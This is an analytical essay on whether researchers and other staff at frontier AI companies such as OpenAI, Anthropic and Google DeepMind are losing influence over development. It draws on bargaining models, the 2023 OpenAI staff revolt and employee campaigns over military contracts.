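# Will AI researchers and employees lose influence over frontier AI development?

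## Who the insiders are and what it means to have influence

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models, which can write software, hold a conversation and carry out research. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who work at these companies decide or help decide how much testing a new model gets before the public can use it, which customers may have it, and how much effort goes into making it safe. Some of the early employees joined because they thought AI was dangerous and wanted to influence how it developed. People disagree about whether such employees will keep that influence as investors, founders, governments and AI systems that do research gain more of it. Much of the disagreement depends on who counts as an insider and what counts as influence.

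### From research groups to very large businesses

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google's other main AI research group in 2023. The combined group had about 6,000 staff in 2025. Because Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of it, it has no market value of its own.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory funded by donors' pledges, and added a for-profit arm in 2019. By March 2026 it had about 4,500 staff and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report carried by Fortune (2026). In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) valued the company at $730 billion, before counting $110 billion of new investment. By November the figure was $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises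 $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its expected valuation in mid-2026 was $965 billion, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, and it was valued at about $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November, according to Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its staff grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, a count EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) took from the company's share filing. More than four in five employees had therefore been there for less than two years.

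All three companies have commercialised, changing from research organisations funded by donors or a parent company into businesses that answer to customers, investors and, after a listing, public shareholders.

### Four groups of insiders

An insider is anyone who works for a frontier AI company, from the chief executive to a recruiter. This group is too broad to analyze as a whole, because its members want different things and have different means of getting them.

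Founders and executives run the company and own much of it. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders together hold about 10 percent, which Reuters calculated was worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, and a special share gives them a majority of votes on most questions put to shareholders. No one else on the staff has a comparable combination of ownership and control. Their reputations and fortunes also depend on the company more than a new engineer's do.

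Capability researchers are the researchers and engineers whose work makes models more powerful. They can't give orders, but they are hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early-2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, relays an unnamed technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and mentions pay packages of $5 million a year or more for the best of them. That is one person's guess, and the number has surely grown, but the pay is some evidence that companies fear losing these people. Bargaining power is what a person or group can get from an employer because losing them would hurt the business. Capability researchers have more of it than most employees anywhere.

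Safety staff find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's models. This often means giving the company reasons to wait, or to spend money on something that brings in no revenue. Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future systems much more capable than people, but depended on others for the computing power to do that work. On resigning in May 2024, Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get what it needed.

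The other employees sell, recruit, write contracts, design products and keep the offices running. Individually, they are easier to replace than a leading researcher, so they tend to act together. In spring 2026, two British unions asked Google to recognise them at DeepMind's London office. Recognition would cover around 1,000 staff, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web reported that the main grievance was a military contract rather than pay.

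These groups overlap. More than 580 Google employees had already signed a letter against the same military work, and The Next Web counted 20 directors and vice presidents among them, as well as senior DeepMind researchers. Some founders still do research, and some safety research makes a model more useful and therefore easier to sell. People in all four groups also own shares, since employees commonly receive part of their pay in stock. Reuters expected Anthropic's listing to enrich administrative staff along with early researchers. A safety researcher with several million dollars in company stock has both a financial and a safety interest in a release date, and the two may conflict.

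There are also partial insiders, who are not employees but have some of the access and resources that employees have. They include the staff of METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do, and of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that does similar work. Partial insiders may get early access to an unreleased model, a look at its internal workings, computing power, incident reports, knowledge of what the company plans to train next, or replies from its chief executive. The company's executives decide who gets access and how much, and they can withdraw it. But partial insiders are usually free of some of the ties that employees have. An outside tester may hold no shares and have no manager at the company to please, although a confidentiality agreement can still limit what the tester may publish.

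### What counts as influence

Influence is the power to change how a decision comes out. Since nobody can be sure what would have happened without a particular person, it helps to define influence in terms of probability. Someone's influence over a decision is the chance of a given outcome if they act, minus the chance of that outcome if they do not.

Before applying the test, one has to say whose influence is in question and, where people act together, treat the whole group as the unit. If 580 people sign a letter and the company gives way, removing any one signature would probably have changed nothing, so no signatory passes the test alone, though the group may pass easily. The test should also count influence that people have without acting. An executive who drops a plan because the researchers would hate it has been influenced by them, even though they did nothing and may never hear of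 the plan. Public records of protests and resignations will miss this kind of influence entirely, and it could be a large part of the influence that scarce staff have.

Influence is easy to confuse with access and visibility, which often accompany it. An engineer may be able to read every line of a company's code yet have no say over when the model is released, while a judge who has never seen the code can order the company to stop the release. Access does help, since it is hard to argue well about a model one has not examined. Visibility is probably the more misleading of the two. A resignation may get a week of newspaper coverage and change nothing at the company, while somebody unknown outside it decides which dangerous abilities a new model is tested for, and so which dangers the executives hear about. Brookings made this less visible influence central to its case for paying less attention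 to chief executives, arguing that even fairly new employees can affect how a model is tested.

Influence is hardest to distinguish from agreement with management. Suppose several hundred employees sign a petition asking their company to delay its next model until outsiders have tested it, the chief executive signs too, and the company delays. If the chief executive had meant to delay all along, the staff got what they wanted but had no influence over the decision. If the chief executive signed because the firm would otherwise have lost its best researchers, the staff did have influence, and the chief executive's signature is evidence of it. If the chief executive wanted the delay, the board did not, and the petition settled the argument, the staff influenced the board through an executive who already agreed with them. If the chief executive signs but the company still releases the model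 on the original date, the petition changed what the chief executive said but not the company's decision.

The signature is consistent with all of these explanations. Better evidence would be what the chief executive had said and planned beforehand, whether the company made any significant sacrifice afterwards, and what a similar company without a petition did at about the same time.

A petition that will probably fail can have more influence than one that will probably succeed. Suppose the friendly chief executive was 90 percent likely to delay without the petition and 95 percent likely with it. The petition will probably succeed, and its influence is five percentage points. Now suppose a petition at a rival firm with a hostile chief executive raises the chance of a delay from 5 percent to 20 percent. That petition will probably fail, but its influence is 15 percentage points, three times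 as large.

The same problem arises with Pacing the Frontier, a petition that Anthropic has partly answered. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would voluntarily accept evaluators working inside the company, but would meet the petition's other requests only if the whole industry did. Letting the evaluators in counts as influence by the signatories only if Anthropic would not have done so without the petition.

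### Exit, voice and real authority

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of what people do when they disagree with an organisation. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change things by speaking up, which he called voice. The founders of Anthropic used exit when they left OpenAI, and the Google letter was an example of voice.

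Hirschman was mostly interested in how exit and voice interact, since exit can both strengthen and weaken voice. Managers listen more to people who could leave, so the possibility of exit gives voice its force. But where leaving is easy, the people who care most about the organisation's faults tend to go first. They were also the most likely to complain, so those who stay complain less. In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty keeps such people from leaving for a time, which gives voice a chance to work.

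This suggests that the effect of quitting an AI company depends heavily on who quits. If a leading capability researcher leaves, the company's next model may be worse and a competitor's may be better. If a safety researcher leaves, the company may lose someone whose job was to slow it down, and an executive who found the safety work a nuisance may not mind. Departures by safety staff therefore have to affect the company in some other way, such as by embarrassing it, deterring recruits, or leading to a new company. Brookings emphasized new companies, which put pressure on the firms their founders left by showing that a different approach can succeed. It also conceded that when people resign because they cannot change a company's direction, others take their places, "often with similar ideas". By the counterfactual test, a departure changes little if the replacement is like-minded.

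A second pair of ideas explains how staff can have influence without threatening to leave. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what is decided. A chief executive may have the right to choose among ten projects but not know which are any good. If an employee does know, and their interests overlap enough for the executive to trust the recommendation, the executive will approve what the employee proposes. The employee then has real authority over the choice, though the executive keeps formal authority.

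In their model, *E* is the probability that the boss learns enough to choose alone, and *e* is the probability that the employee does. An informed boss picks the option they like best, so the employee's choice prevails when the employee is informed and the boss is not, which has probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, the employee gets their way 72 percent of the time. If *E* rises to 0.7, the figure falls to 27 percent, even though the employee has the same knowledge and rights as before.

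Staff can therefore lose real authority in at least two ways without any change in the rules. Leaders can become better informed from some other source, or they can stop believing that the staff share their goals. Growth may increase staff authority. Aghion and Tirole argued that a boss with too many subordinates to follow closely learns less about each project and leaves more decisions to the people below. The head of a testing team at a company of 5,300 may well have more real authority over testing than the same person had at a company of 200 where the founders read every result.

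### The decisions at stake

Influence is always influence over something. At a frontier AI company, five kinds of decision matter most for safety:

- what to train, meaning how large and capable the next model should be and which abilities to aim for;
- when to release a model, to whom, and after what tests;
- how to divide computing power between training, paying customers and safety research;
- which contracts to sign, above all with armed forces and intelligence agencies;
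- which laws to support or oppose.

Staff influence varies across these decisions. Testing and release depend on technical findings that executives cannot easily produce, so the people who run the tests can hold real authority, though Brookings doubted that any one employee could stop a release. Leaders control the budgets for training runs, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Computing power is now the largest cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel, according to the filing figures in EconoTimes. A company needs very little from its researchers to sign a contract with a ministry or take a position on a bill, so staff influence those decisions mainly by speaking up, plus whatever leverage the threat of leaving gives them.

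### Four readings of the question

"Insiders will lose influence" can mean at least four things:

1. Each employee counts for less, because there are more employees.
2. The staff as a body count for less against the founders, executives and board.
3. Safety staff count for less against capability researchers and the people who build and sell products.
4. The company as a whole, leaders and staff together, counts for less against outsiders such as investors, suppliers, governments and courts.

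People who argue about the subject often switch between these senses of influence, but one can easily fall while another rises. Anthropic grew from 940 employees to 5,300, which made each employee a smaller part of the staff. Yet the company also created a class of shares for employees other than the co-founders, with votes on what Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz read the arrangement as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

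Employees as a whole can also gain influence while safety staff lose it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman; most of the employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned. Few workforces have shown such power over the people formally in charge. But the board belonged to a non-profit whose legal duty was to its mission rather than to investors, and anyone who had counted on that board to restrain the company had reason to think safety staff were worse off afterwards. Hiring can have a similar effect more slowly. Fortune reported that OpenAI's new recruits in 2026 would go largely into product development, engineering, research and sales. If a safety team stays the same size while those departments double, its influence within the company falls, even if the workforce as a whole has more influence than ever.

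Pressure from outside, by contrast, can leave the balance of influence within the company unchanged. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, suppliers and competitors. If one of them imposed terms that Anthropic could not refuse, the chief executive and the most junior tester would both lose their say over those terms. Outside pressure can also strengthen some insiders. For example, a law that forbids release without a safety test takes a choice away from the company but gives new power to the people who run the test.

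Headcount is evidence for the first reading and for very little else. Even on that reading, each person has a smaller share of something much bigger, since Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to EconoTimes. An employee with one chance in a thousand of changing a decision that affects a billion people may have less influence than an early colleague had over a research prototype, but more reason to use that influence.

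## Scarce skills as a source of power

Researchers at a frontier AI company have little formal authority, so most arguments that they will keep their influence start from how hard they are to replace. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Few people can do the work.
2. Rivals would hire those people if they left.
3. Their departure would cost the company a great deal.
4. Management therefore has to take their wishes into account.

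Evidence that few people can do the work comes mainly from people who recruit them or invest in their companies. The figure in Brookings is perhaps 100 people worldwide. In Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese market for AI staff, a recruiter estimated that about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Both numbers are rough, but there is good reason for them to be small, since people learn this job by doing it and only a few companies own enough chips to let anyone practise. They learn a "recipe" that covers how big to make the model, how to mix the training data, and which promising methods fail.

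Rivals do hire such people. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) relayed reports that nearly 70 specialists left the main model-building team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in a year, and that about 30 of them went to Tencent. But the value of an outside offer depends on how many companies can make one. A recruiter in the same article counted only about a dozen Chinese companies that could still pay for heavy pretraining. If more companies give up pretraining, specialists in it will have fewer places to go, however rare their skill is.

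The commentator 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an essay on AI pay, considered what a departure costs the employer. A failed training run on tens of thousands of chips can waste tens of millions of yuan in a few days, and sometimes more than 100 million (about $14 million). Someone who prevents one such failure saves enough to cover several years of a very large salary. 宁 argued that employers set the highest pay by asking what they would lose if a rival had the person. On this view, the premium depends more on the position than on the person who holds it, so a researcher who is as able as before can lose it when the bottleneck in building models moves.

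Even if a researcher's skills are scarce, management needs to heed the researcher only if the researcher would leave over the issue and managers believe it. The researcher must also want something that money cannot replace. If a company answers a complaint about safety testing with a raise, and the researcher accepts, the researcher has used bargaining power but gained no influence over testing.

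Researchers' influence also depends on their colleagues wanting the same thing, because teams hold much of the power. Sanders and Schneier (2026) criticised the belief in lone geniuses in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, citing a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 which found that larger collaborations produced work with greater impact. If that holds for frontier models, one departure from a strong team may do limited harm because the others can cover for the person who left, but nobody is left to do so if the whole team leaves.

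### Belfield's forecast

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) examined campaigns by AI researchers between 2013 and 2019 and asked whether they would keep succeeding. In one campaign, in 2018, 50 researchers threatened to boycott a Korean university over its links with an arms company, and the university soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons. Belfield attributed the campaigns' successes to a coherent shared culture and to high demand for a small number of people.

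The analysis used two frameworks. One treats AI researchers as an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share beliefs about how their field works and what policy should aim for. Such communities tend to persuade when five conditions hold:

- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
- the experts have access to decision-makers and understand them;
- good data exist, and the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions;
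- the decision is at an early or technical stage;
- the experts are credible and more united than their opponents.

In 2020, Belfield thought all five broadly favoured AI researchers and expected their access to last. But Belfield also thought the "window of influence may be shrinking", because the issue would become less new and more political, and the terms of debate would become more fixed. Belfield did not expect the window to close, because the subject would stay technically complex.

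The other framework treats researchers as workers with bargaining power. It again has five factors, and Belfield gave a forecast for each.

| Factor | Belfield's assessment in 2020 | Belfield's forecast | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Favourable: they need constant upkeep, and companies that sell to the public fear bad publicity | Little change | Upkeep still matters, but nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through other technology companies' marketplaces |
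| Structure of bargaining | Unfavourable: few unions, many confidentiality agreements | Little change, perhaps a slight improvement | Unions are seeking recognition at DeepMind's London office |
| Method of production | Favourable: companies need highly skilled staff and cannot run on a skeleton crew | Little change, unless work shifts from research to implementation | Still true of leading specialists, some of whom fear automation |
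| Supply and demand | Favourable: demand exceeds supply | Supply will grow, but demand may keep pace or grow faster | Demand has outrun supply for the best people |
| Commitment to collective action | Fairly strong | Uncertain | Very strong at OpenAI in 2023, with signs of weakening since |

Belfield left two of these questions open. The first was how supply and demand would balance, which was uncertain partly because estimates of the existing talent pool ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000 people, depending on who was counted. The second was whether newcomers would share the outlook of a generation that had all attended the same small conferences. That outlook seemed to affect behaviour. In a small British survey that Belfield cited, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers.

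An appendix applied the idea of a veto player, someone who must agree before a change can happen, to military AI in the United States. Companies and the government had apparently thought they were the only two veto players until employees refused to go along. Belfield expected employees to remain a veto player if they stayed united, though the Pentagon and Silicon Valley might reach an accommodation. In 2026 Google employees were again protesting against military work, which suggests that management no longer thought it needed their consent, if it ever had.

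Five years later, Brookings made a bolder version of the bargaining argument. It attributed researchers' power to supply and demand, said they may be "the most powerful workforce in modern history", and predicted that their power would grow along with the technology. It also argued that this would be welcome because employees have less ego at stake than executives, hear more criticism, and have less incentive to maximise the company's share value.

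The commentary acknowledged several limits. Leaders control the training budgets, and new recruits may admire their employer more and be slower to criticise it. Using power also takes effort, and employees had barely begun to organise. The commentary therefore suggested that they press for a seat on the board or for a works council, a body of elected staff whom management must consult. Its claim about share value is weaker than the rest, since many of these employees own a lot of stock. The commentary partly acknowledged this when it called the line between worker and owner a gradient.

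### The pay war and after

Meta's recruiting in 2025 gave a clear answer to Belfield's question about supply and demand. In July, Meta, the owner of Facebook, was hiring for a new superintelligence laboratory, and reports put its largest signing bonuses at $100 million. According to 宁, Sam Altman publicly confirmed that Meta was making offers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also confirmed the offers and called them cheap compared with the value a company could create. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. None of the three was a neutral witness, because Altman and Mann had an interest in keeping their staff and Meta had more offers to negotiate.

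Sanders and Schneier cited a report that Meta had made an even larger offer, $250 million over four years, to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up. They also described "reverse acquihires", in which a large company hires a start-up's best people without buying the start-up. For comparison, Belfield had cited pay of $300,000 to $500,000 a year for specialists with little experience, and millions for the top names.

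These sums are some evidence of scarcity, but less than they appear to be. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, according to Sanders and Schneier. The entire $250 million package is less than 0.1% of that, so companies with such budgets can afford to make the offer without being sure that the researcher is indispensable. 宁 also concluded that pay depends on how much cash employers have, and could fall quickly if investment in data centres slowed.

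Many researchers left despite the money. According to figures from People in AI, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent, and its median researcher had been there for 0.8 years. In the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve AI systems.

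In China, pay rose for ordinary researchers as well as stars. One researcher told Wallstreetcn that an ordinary algorithm researcher would now accept a package of no less than about 2 million yuan, up from about 1 million the year before.

All this movement supports the claim that rivals will hire anyone who leaves, but it may also make researchers' skills less scarce, so that each departure does less harm to the company. Wallstreetcn described how researchers carry recipes from one company to the next, sometimes revealing details as early as the job interview, until no company can keep a lead for long. Once several companies have the recipe, each person who knows it is easier to replace.

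The evidence on shared culture, which Belfield asked about, is less encouraging. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expressed concern about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission. Some researchers also feared that their premium would not last, because AI systems might take over more of the work of building models. Researchers who expect to lose bargaining power soon have reason to use it now, whether to press for safety or to take the largest offer. The offer is probably the stronger motive for most people, because they keep its benefits but share those of a safer release with everyone.

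Researchers accept lower pay in exchange for other things they want. Sanders and Schneier cited studies in which industry jobs that allowed researchers to publish attracted people at salaries roughly 20 percent lower than comparable jobs that did not. Leading researchers told Axios that they cared about computing power, influence over what their company builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach. But most of these wishes concern the researcher's own work, and a company can satisfy them without changing when it releases a model.

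### What a threat to leave can win

A simple calculation helps to show which demands scarce staff can expect to win. Suppose that a group will leave with probability *p* if management refuses its demand, and that its departure would cost the company an amount *L*. Refusing then has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. If yielding costs *c*, managers who care only about money should yield when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*.

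The ratio *c* / *L* is the threshold, the lowest probability of departure at which yielding becomes the cheaper choice.

In a hypothetical example, a month of progress is worth $2 billion to a company, and losing the group would set the company back 12 months, so *L* is $24 billion. The group objects to a $25 million payment, perhaps a political donation, and dropping it would cost the company the same amount. Dividing $25 million by $24 billion gives a threshold of about 0.1 percent, so managers should drop the payment even if they think the chance of the group leaving is only about one in a thousand.

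If the same group asks for a three-month delay to a release, which would cost $6 billion, the threshold rises to 25 percent. The group's skills and outside offers are unchanged, but managers will give way only if they think it is about 240 times more likely to carry out its threat than they needed to in the first case.

A more valuable company might seem to have more to lose and so give way more easily. The table shows what happens if a month becomes worth $4 billion.

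| | Month worth $2 billion | Month worth $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the group leaves | $24 billion | $48 billion |
| Threshold for dropping the $25 million payment | about 0.1% | about 0.05% |
| Threshold for a three-month delay | 25% | 25% |

The threshold for the payment halves, but the threshold for the delay stays at three months divided by 12. A month's value cancels out because it multiplies both the cost of waiting and the cost of losing the group. On these assumptions, commercial success helps staff win things with a fixed price but doesn't help them win a delay.

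Safety staff have much less leverage under this calculation. If a safety team's departure would set the company back by half a month, *L* is $1 billion at the original value. The team could still get the payment dropped, at a threshold of 2.5 percent, but it could not win the delay by threatening to leave, because the delay costs six times as much as losing the entire team.

This argument depends on several assumptions. The probability *p* must count only the extra chance of departure caused by a refusal, since people who were going to take a rival's offer anyway add nothing to the threat. Managers must estimate *p* correctly, weigh a possible loss by its probability times its size, and have no views of their own about the demand. The group must act together, so that managers can't keep half of its members by offering them bonuses. Yielding must also not encourage further demands, which would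 raise its true cost above *c*.

The figures for *c* and *L* are simplifications too. A donation might be worth far more to the company than the amount donated. If dropping it cost the company $1 billion in lost advantage, the threshold would be about 4 percent. In a close race, a three-month delay might lose customers for good, which would raise *c*, and a group that joined the leading rival would do more damage than one that retired, which would raise *L*. If AI systems could do enough of the group's work to cut the setback to six months, the threshold for the delay would double to 50 percent.

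### The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as its chairman, and Brockman then quit. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted the remaining directors to resign and Altman to return. Mobile World Live reported that they also asked the board to bring back Brockman and appoint two independent directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd.

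Investors and the two ousted executives seem to have helped the campaign. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the petition. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, a director who voted for the dismissal, testified in 2026 that the board had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup". Her evidence is second-hand, and she was on the losing side. The board also made the organisers' job easier. It never persuaded executives and employees that Altman should go, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal.

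Nearly everyone signed, but for different reasons. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had helped to remove him. He later testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also signed, and later testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Others told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech. These people's signatures are poor evidence that they trusted Altman, since they show only that each person preferred signing to what they expected to happen otherwise.

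Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. In *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, Clark, Holmes and Victor spoke to three former employees who had planned to sell and now expected no sale or a lower price. Shontell judged the deal effectively dead unless Altman came back. Nobody can say how many people signed for the money, out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had behaved badly. But the planned sale meant that employees and investors would both gain if Altman returned.

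The shares also made the threat less believable, since a move to Microsoft could have cost employees much of that money. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relayed Business Insider's finding that many had little wish to go, for financial reasons and because they saw Microsoft as bureaucratic. The directors apparently suspected this. According to The Irish Times, they were ready on Monday to test whether people would really quit, but Altman was back by Wednesday.

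The calculation above helps to explain why a partial bluff worked. If nearly all the staff left, OpenAI would lose almost everything, so even a modest chance of that was serious. And the chance was not negligible, because Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who wanted one. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned and extended the offer to employees whose visas were at risk. Yielding did the business very little harm, since Altman's return pleased the investors, the largest partner and the staff.

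The directors stood to lose their seats and any hope of restraining Altman if they yielded. But refusing would not have restrained him either, because Altman, Brockman and most of the researchers would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, where OpenAI's board had no authority. The non-profit's formal power over the company gave it little control once the people who made the company valuable could leave together and continue elsewhere.

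It is harder to say how much the staff contributed to the result, because others were pushing for the same outcome. Investors were exploring legal action, and Microsoft's chief executive said he would back Altman wherever he worked. But the investors could not vote the directors out, and a lawsuit might have taken months, while a walkout could have emptied the company within days. The staff's threat to leave was therefore probably decisive, though much of its force came from Microsoft's offer to hire them.

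McCauley, Helen Toner and Sutskever left the board, and Taylor became chairman. The staff won most of what they had asked for, though Altman and Brockman did not get board seats at first. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, The Mendocino Voice reported. OpenAI later disbanded Campbell's team and another that worked on keeping future AI under human control. The revolt may not have caused those decisions, but it removed two of the people best placed to object.

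The revolt is strong evidence that a mass threat to leave can overcome a board, but only weak evidence that it can overcome investors. Brookings counted it among its evidence that employees can hold their leaders to account, but the employees acted on behalf of the chief executive and alongside the company's investors. Had they threatened to leave unless OpenAI delayed its next model by six months, the same investors would have had reason to oppose them, and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models to its own customers, would have had less reason to offer them jobs.

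### Whether growth dilutes this power

Organisers at a company of about 4,500 people would need nearly 4,400 signatures to match the share of OpenAI's staff who signed in 2023, and many of the signatories would never have met. As Belfield warned, a larger community may be less cohesive, although university courses in AI ethics might make newcomers more willing to object. Repeating the 2023 revolt looks much harder, at least without a chief executive and several investors to help organise it.

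Defenders of the bargaining argument can reply that researchers' leverage depends little on how many people a company employs. A company that hires 1,000 salespeople would still lose just as much if the people who run its pretraining left. The group of top AI specialists seems to stay small even in very large companies. A recruiter told Wallstreetcn that each big Chinese technology company had perhaps 10 to 20 AI specialists on pay packages above 10 million yuan, and that the industry notices their every move.

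This reply is mostly right about the specialists. A larger company can train others to do their work and divide the recipe among more people, so that no small group holds all of it. Meta replaced nearly all the research scientists it lost in a year, which suggests that most of them are replaceable at a price, although headcount doesn't measure whether the replacements were as good.

The reply also leaves out most insiders. If only a few dozen people now have bargaining power, nearly all of them are capability researchers, and the rest of the staff must rely on those few to share their concerns. A small group is also much cheaper to buy off. In the invented example, suppose 30 people make up the group whose departure would set the company back 12 months. Management could offer each of them $100 million to stay and drop the demand for a three-month delay. That would cost $3 billion, half the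 cost of the delay, so the group would win only if enough members refused the money.

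## Letters, petitions and unions

Most insiders have too little bargaining power to get their way alone, so since 2018 they have tried open letters, protests, petitions, a union and political donations. If managers weigh the downsides of yielding against those of refusing, these campaigns should win when the demand is easy to meet or management already partly agrees with it. They should lose when yielding would put revenue or a government contract at risk.

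The journalist Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, drew a simpler lesson from the same history: letters and protests used to work and no longer do. The large campaigns are few enough to compare directly.

| Campaign | Demand | Who took part | Cost of yielding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Give up a Pentagon contract | Several thousand employees | One contract, small beside Google's revenue | Google did not renew the contract in 2019 |
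| Protests over Israel, Google, 2024 | End a cloud contract with the Israeli government | At least the 50 people Google dismissed | A share of $1.2 billion | Google fired the protesters and kept the contract |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Refuse to let the Pentagon use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight | Nearly 1,000 people at Google and over 100 at OpenAI | Classified military work, and possible retaliation | Both companies signed deals for "any lawful use" |
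| Illinois liability bill, OpenAI, 2026 | Stop supporting a legal shield for AI companies | Some OpenAI staff, number unknown | Legal protection that might never have become law | OpenAI switched to a stricter bill |
| Leading the Future, OpenAI, 2026 | Separate OpenAI from a political fund that Greg Brockman financed | Some OpenAI staff, number unknown | Nothing for OpenAI, since the money was Brockman's | Brockman did not pay a planned second $25 million |
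| DeepMind union, May 2026 onwards | A ban on harmful technology, an ethics body and a right to refuse projects | Staff in London, membership unknown | Military contracts, and control over future ones | No recognition by 1 December, with a ballot expected |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for tools that could slow AI development worldwide | 1,324 people, including chief scientists and a chief executive | Nothing immediate | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

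### Military contracts

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in it, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. Nothing suggests that Google planned to drop the contract before the employees objected, so the employees very probably changed its decision.

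They did not change much at the Pentagon. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over the work, and Lovely noted that the Pentagon later used Anthropic's models for classified tasks through Maven. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also removed the pledge on weapons in February 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a blog post that relayed reporting by WIRED.

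In 2024 Google fired 50 protesters who objected to a cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon had signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Google presumably didn't expect many valuable colleagues to quit in response, and the firings made joining the next protest riskier. But the protesters came from across a very large company, and rival AI laboratories were not necessarily competing to hire them, so the episode is weak evidence about what Google would do if its leading AI researchers protested.

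In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to drop limits on military use that Anthropic had refused to give up. People with no ties to the companies organised an open letter, We Will Not Be Divided, for staff at Google and OpenAI. The signatories urged their leaders to stand together and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures in the first days, about half of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,000.

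Management seemed to agree. Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, Engadget reported. Yet OpenAI and Google both later signed agreements for classified work, as did SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Reflection. Google still says that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", so its staff have their employer's agreement in principle, but they lack a contract that forbids those uses. Lovely judged that the safeguards the companies had offered instead were easy to get around.

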